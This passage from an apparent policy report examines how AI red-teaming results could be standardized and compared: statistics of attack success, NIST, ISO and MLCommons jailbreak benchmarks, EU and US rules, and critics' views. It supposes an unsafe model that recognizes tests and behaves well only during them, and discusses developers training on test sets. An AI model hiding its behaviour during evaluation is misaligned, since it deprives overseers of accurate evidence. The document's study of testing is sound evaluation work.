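These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark requests often come in families with similar wording, and requests in a family are as closely related as one competitor's attacks. With ten requests per family and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which is too few to detect the tenfold change. Counting related attempts as independent can cause a much larger error with human attackers. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a new automated attacker that shares nothing with the first.

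The second assumption is that the laboratory knows q₁ and q₀. It can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a reference system known to be unsafe, much as an institute might use a practice system with planted flaws. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such references but almost never report how often their procedure breaks them. The estimate also needs many campaigns. If a team breaks the reference in nine campaigns out of ten, the 95 percent interval for q₁ runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent. With q₀ at 10 percent, one failed campaign against the real target could then change the odds by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 360. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because somebody has to supply a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

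Finally, the calculations assume that the target does not react to being tested. Suppose an unsafe system recognizes four out of five campaigns as tests and behaves perfectly in those. A procedure that breaks the reference 90 percent of the time will break this system only 18 percent of the time. With q₀ at 10 percent, a failed campaign now changes the odds by a factor of 1.1 instead of 9. The laboratory would still report a factor of 9, because its results would not reveal the problem. If the system recognizes every campaign run with a procedure as a test, repeating the procedure adds no evidence.

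### What two laboratories would have to fix and report

Before they start, two laboratories that want comparable success rates would have to agree on:

1. the exact version and settings of the system, including its tools, safeguards and randomness;
2. the goals, how they chose them, and what response counts as success for each;
3. the attackers' access, information and time, and whether they may adapt their attacks to this system;
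4. the number of attempts per goal, when to stop, and whether one success is enough;
5. the judge, including its version, instructions and cutoff.

Afterwards they would have to publish the number of successes and trials, state whether a trial is a response, a goal or a campaign, and show how the share of broken goals rises with the number of attempts. They would also need results for plain repetition, the judge's error rates on each system, the similarity between related trials, and the procedure's success rate on reference systems. Some of this takes new work, such as labelling responses by hand, but a laboratory already has much of the information.

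Developers often don't publish even basic counts. In nine reports on major AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. It came from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, where four of 328 requests produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each request, and the report didn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could work out the failure rate per request but not the rate per response, which is the one users would experience.

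The laboratories could also score each other's saved responses, to separate disagreements about scoring from differences in the attackers, the settings or chance.

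## What current AI evaluation standards include and leave out

By late 2026, official guidance covered most of what two laboratories would have to agree on to compare results from fixed benchmarks, but neither NIST nor ISO had finished a standard for red teaming.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. CAISI asked for comments by March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version, and international guidance published in July still cited the draft.

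The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's recommended practices. Under these, evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark, record settings such as the number of trials per question, look for bugs, and claim no more than the results support. The draft treats measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing full transcripts as emerging practices.

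Most of this would help a laboratory that runs a fixed list of attacks, but would be of little use to a team searching for new ones. CAISI acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. It may have fewer people to write them. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

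The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had barely improved. Agents often coped with technical failures such as timeouts, yet could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers recommended repeating every task and systematically varying the wording, even in ordinary benchmarks. This would bring benchmarks a little closer to adversarial testing, although an average over many wordings would still hide the wording that produced the worst result.

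### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

In February 2026, NIST published a second document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

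The two can have the same estimate but very different uncertainties. If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and each of n questions gets m independent trials, the variance of the measured score is

for benchmark accuracy: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nm

for generalized accuracy: variance of pᵢ between questions ÷ n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nm

Suppose a model always answers the same 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly and gets the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is 80 percent, give or take about 5.5 points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the same questions would not narrow that range.

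The distinction is also useful for a library of attacks, but it doesn't account for new kinds of attack. CAISI's standard attacks on an agent succeeded 11 percent of the time. If that figure had come from 200 independent attacks, the 95 percent interval for the success rate of similar attacks would have been about 7 to 15 percent. Skilled attackers then developed their own attacks, which succeeded 81 percent of the time. The interval would have been correct for attacks like those in the library, but it would not have applied to the new ones because they were too different.

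Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are statistical models that estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tried these on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to the accompanying announcement, NIST's *New Report*, a set of language models averaged about 83 percent on two different tasks but answered individual questions more consistently when they were about tables than when they were about logic. The same analysis could separate attack goals that always succeed from those that succeed occasionally.

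One of their findings is that, on a benchmark of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Experts asked to rate attacks by difficulty may be no better at predicting which ones a model will resist.

### Hidden data and customized tests

In July 2026 NIST started its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on sequestered data, as its face recognition programme does. Some participants supply unpublished data and a task, and others supply models. NIST provides the metrics and scoring, and plans a public leaderboard with named models and measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, but NIST hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually.

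The first tasks in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none includes an attacker (NIST, 2026). The basic design would allow a security company to contribute a secret set of attacks, and NIST would be a more neutral host than a company that sells defences. But the results would apply only to that set. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns in its answers to common questions that results on the present tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

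NIST took nearly the opposite approach in a draft it published in August. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organization's own objectives. Like an athletics competition, the assessment consists of several events, and an organization could presumably make red teaming one of them. Customized tests may well be more valid for the organization that designs them, but they are harder to compare because two organizations can follow the method correctly and end up with different events.

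### What the international network left out

Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Fuller guidance for independent evaluators followed in July.

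*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated capability tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. It explicitly excludes red-team testing, even simple automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes tests of agents, of how models tend to behave, and of how much they help people carry out difficult tasks. The network said it might cover these areas later. Starting with capability tests is defensible, but it leaves out most of the tests that motivated governments to set up AI safety institutes.

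Still, one part of the guidance would suit red teaming well. The network advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but not necessarily the same prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may make another look less capable than it is, so an evaluator trying to find the upper limit of a model's ability may have to adjust the prompts. The evaluator should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

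A red team could likewise use the same judge for every system and different attacks on each. A log of the changes to the attacks would let readers see when the effort was unequal, such as forty approaches tried on one model and three on another, though it would not make the effort equal.

The network also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. In attack testing, evaluators could end up counting forbidden words because nobody has a reliable way to score whether a set of instructions would work.

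### ISO's unfinished red-teaming specification

ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, published in November 2025, explains how to apply their existing software-testing standards to AI systems. Work on Part 7, which is to cover red teaming, began in April 2025. It was still at an early stage in August 2026, when *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, showed it as an approved work item.

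The planned ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will define terms and give guidance on identifying risks and routes of attack, planning and running the exercise, reporting the findings, and fitting red teaming into a system's development. Because it is meant for every type of AI system, it can hardly set a team size or a number of attempts; a sensible number for a chatbot may be useless for a car. It will more likely provide a shared vocabulary and an outline for reports, much as the standard for detecting fake faces and fingerprints did.

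Part 8 is more likely to be specific because it covers only generative AI systems that take text and return text. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is to contain requirements as well as guidance, and methods for interpreting results. A working group has prepared a draft, but it builds partly on Part 7, which is also unfinished.

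### A benchmark for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has the closest thing to a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks. Its AILuminate benchmark first measures how often a system responds unacceptably to ordinary harmful prompts, then repeats the test with jailbreak techniques. MLCommons calls the drop in performance under attack the "resilience gap".

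The grades compare each system with a reference system, as MLCommons explains. The boundaries on its results page imply that the reference gave violating responses 15.4 percent of the time, so the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed limit) | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1–7.7% |
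| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |

The grade "Good" is generous, since a system that receives it may give a violating response to more than one prompt in five. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that none of 39 unnamed systems did better than Good under attack. Thirty-five of them received a lower grade under attack than their ordinary safety grade, 29 by one step and six by two.

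These drops are hard to interpret because each grade covers a wide range of rates. A system would lose a grade if its rate rose from 22 to 24 percent but keep its grade if the rate rose from 8 to 23 percent. Publishing the rates themselves would solve this.

The MLCommons benchmark standardizes much more than most red-teaming exercises, including the attacks, the categories of harm, the judge and the report. MLCommons keeps the attack texts secret. But version 0.5 tests only English, and only one message at a time, so it leaves out attackers who respond to the model's replies. MLCommons also considers the judge's error rates too high for high-stakes decisions. It planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June its website still offered version 0.5, marked as a draft.

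### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers must carry out and document these tests, and must evaluate their models with standardized, up-to-date protocols and tools. The act does not name a protocol, and in effect it required companies to use standards that others had yet to write.

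A code of practice gives developers one way to comply. The international network notes that it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These mean, roughly, that the result does not come from a fault in the test, that it holds outside the laboratory, and that others can obtain it.

Reproducibility in adversarial testing can mean that others can rerun a known attack, or that a second team would find the same attack independently. The first is quite feasible, because a company can save the attack's exact text and the model's settings so that someone else can run it again and see how often it works. The second is much harder to show. A regulator who accepts only the first kind of evidence will learn that the reported flaws are real, but not whether another team would have found worse ones.

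Starting in 2028, the US state of Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. An audit need not involve an attack, since an auditor can read records and interview staff to check whether a company followed its own safety policy. Auditors who do want to test the models under attack have no finished NIST or ISO method to follow, so two auditors could reasonably do very different amounts of work.

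Federal testing is voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalized a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests measure what a model can do to other people's computers, so a model could do badly on them and still be easy for an attacker to hijack.

### Is this just software testing?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has argued that AI evaluators should stop reinventing the wheel. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, place red teaming within the established methods for testing software, and reply to three supposed differences:

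- AI can endanger people, but so can other software. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, killed several patients because its program sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order.
- AI has to cope with unfamiliar situations, but so does the software in a car's automatic brakes.
- AI is unpredictable, but small changes can also have drastic effects on ordinary programs. In 2021 altering a byte or so of network traffic could give an attacker control of NGINX, a widely used web server.

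Spring and Bawa are convincing about how to organize testing. Laboratories have long known how to plan a test, record versions and track faults, and ISO is taking the same approach by building its AI series on software standards. Spring and Bawa also point out that the kind of software fault in the Therac-25 is hard to reproduce and hard to trace to particular lines of code. This weakens the natural objection that a programmer can often correct a faulty line, whereas a developer who trains a model to refuse one wording can't be sure it will refuse others.

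This parallel doesn't help with reproducibility. Different teams found different flaws in the voting machines that researchers attacked in the 2000s, even though those machines ran ordinary software. Established testing methods would make AI red teaming more orderly, and probably better, but they wouldn't make different teams' findings agree.

The vocabulary is unsettled. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as safety and security evaluation by a third party, which excludes a company's own red team and includes tests without any attacker.

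### Borrowed words

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is more doubtful about borrowing from computer security. Participants at its December 2024 workshop on AI testing acknowledged that there were no best practices for red teaming. A red team in computer security usually tries to get into a particular network or building, and it is fairly clear whether it has succeeded. With a language model, somebody first has to decide what counts as breaking it. People also use "red teaming" for tests of what a model can do, which need not involve overcoming any defence.

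If one company reports 50 hours of "red teaming" by people trying to defeat its safeguards, and another uses the same term for 50 hours of asking biology questions, a buyer may think the two did the same thing. IAPS, a think tank, made a similar point in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* and asked NIST to define the different types of red teaming.

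The best answer to CSET's doubts is that poor vocabulary is a reason to write a standard. Committees can agree on definitions more easily than on most things, and ISO's Part 7 is supposed to supply them. Adversarial testing of AI has also become more like computer security testing with the arrival of AI agents, because it is usually clear whether a hijacked agent took a forbidden action.

CSET favours more standardization and suggests, among other things, that testers always attack a second version of the model that has no safeguards. This is a good suggestion because if the unprotected version can't give useful instructions for making a weapon either, the protected version's failure to do so doesn't show whether its safeguards work. The unprotected version could also serve as a positive control. The developer would have to supply it, though, and trust the laboratory to keep it secure.

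Another idea is to use edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ, to compare the prompts that defeat the safeguards on different versions of a model. CSET suggests that this might help researchers sort such prompts into categories and improve the model's defences. But edit distance would be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Translating a request into Marathi changes nearly every character and takes a few seconds, while an expert might need a week to find a one-word change that works.

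### A published test is a test to train for

Perhaps the most serious objection is that specifying a test precisely defeats its purpose. A standard has to describe a test exactly so that different laboratories can run it the same way. But vendors may then overfit their models to the test, and a model may also recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. On this view, a useful test has to be unpredictable, so it can't be described exactly.

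The objection applies strongly to a published list of attacks but much less to the other parts of a standard. A developer gains little from knowing in advance that testers will have three weeks, full access to the system's tools and a particular scoring rule. An institute can publish these details and keep the attacks secret.

Partial secrecy can also help to detect training on the test. The ordinary AILuminate safety benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. Suppose a system gives violating responses to 5 percent of the public prompts and 6 percent of the private ones. If the prompts are independent and the two sets equally difficult, the standard error of the difference is

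√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 12,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29 percentage points.

A one-point gap would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance, and would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice set. But this comparison can't detect a developer who trained on the general style of both sets, or a model that recognizes both as tests. The objection still applies in those cases, and the only good remedy is to keep inventing attacks that don't resemble the old ones.

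### Starting with reports and access

Because attacks are so hard to standardize, some proposals start with the practices surrounding them. Participants at CSET's workshop wanted companies to disclose enough for outsiders to assess a red-teaming exercise, and CSET suggested that NIST collect and publish best practices. CSET hoped people could eventually judge which of two systems had undergone better red teaming, though neither result would guarantee safety.

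AI companies have started with a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed it in November 2026. It rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. It resembles the system that security researchers use to rate software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). A common scale would improve on counting successful jailbreaks, which may give equal weight to a trick that makes a chatbot swear and one that unlocks detailed help with cyberattacks.

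However, ratings require judgement, and raters can disagree, just as smart card evaluators can disagree about how many points to give an attack. An institute could measure the disagreement cheaply by having several laboratories rate the same fifty jailbreaks and comparing the results. It should probably do this before anyone uses the scale in a contract or regulation, especially since the companies whose products are rated helped design the scale.

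CSET accepts that companies have understandable reasons to withhold details, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding helping attackers. Companies could give the full record to an institute or auditor in confidence and publish only the team's size, time, access and results. But better reporting would not make testers attack harder. Two inexperienced testers could spend an afternoon on a model, find nothing, and fully meet a reporting standard by disclosing those facts. A buyer who read the report would see how weak the evidence was, but many buyers would check only whether the test had followed the standard.
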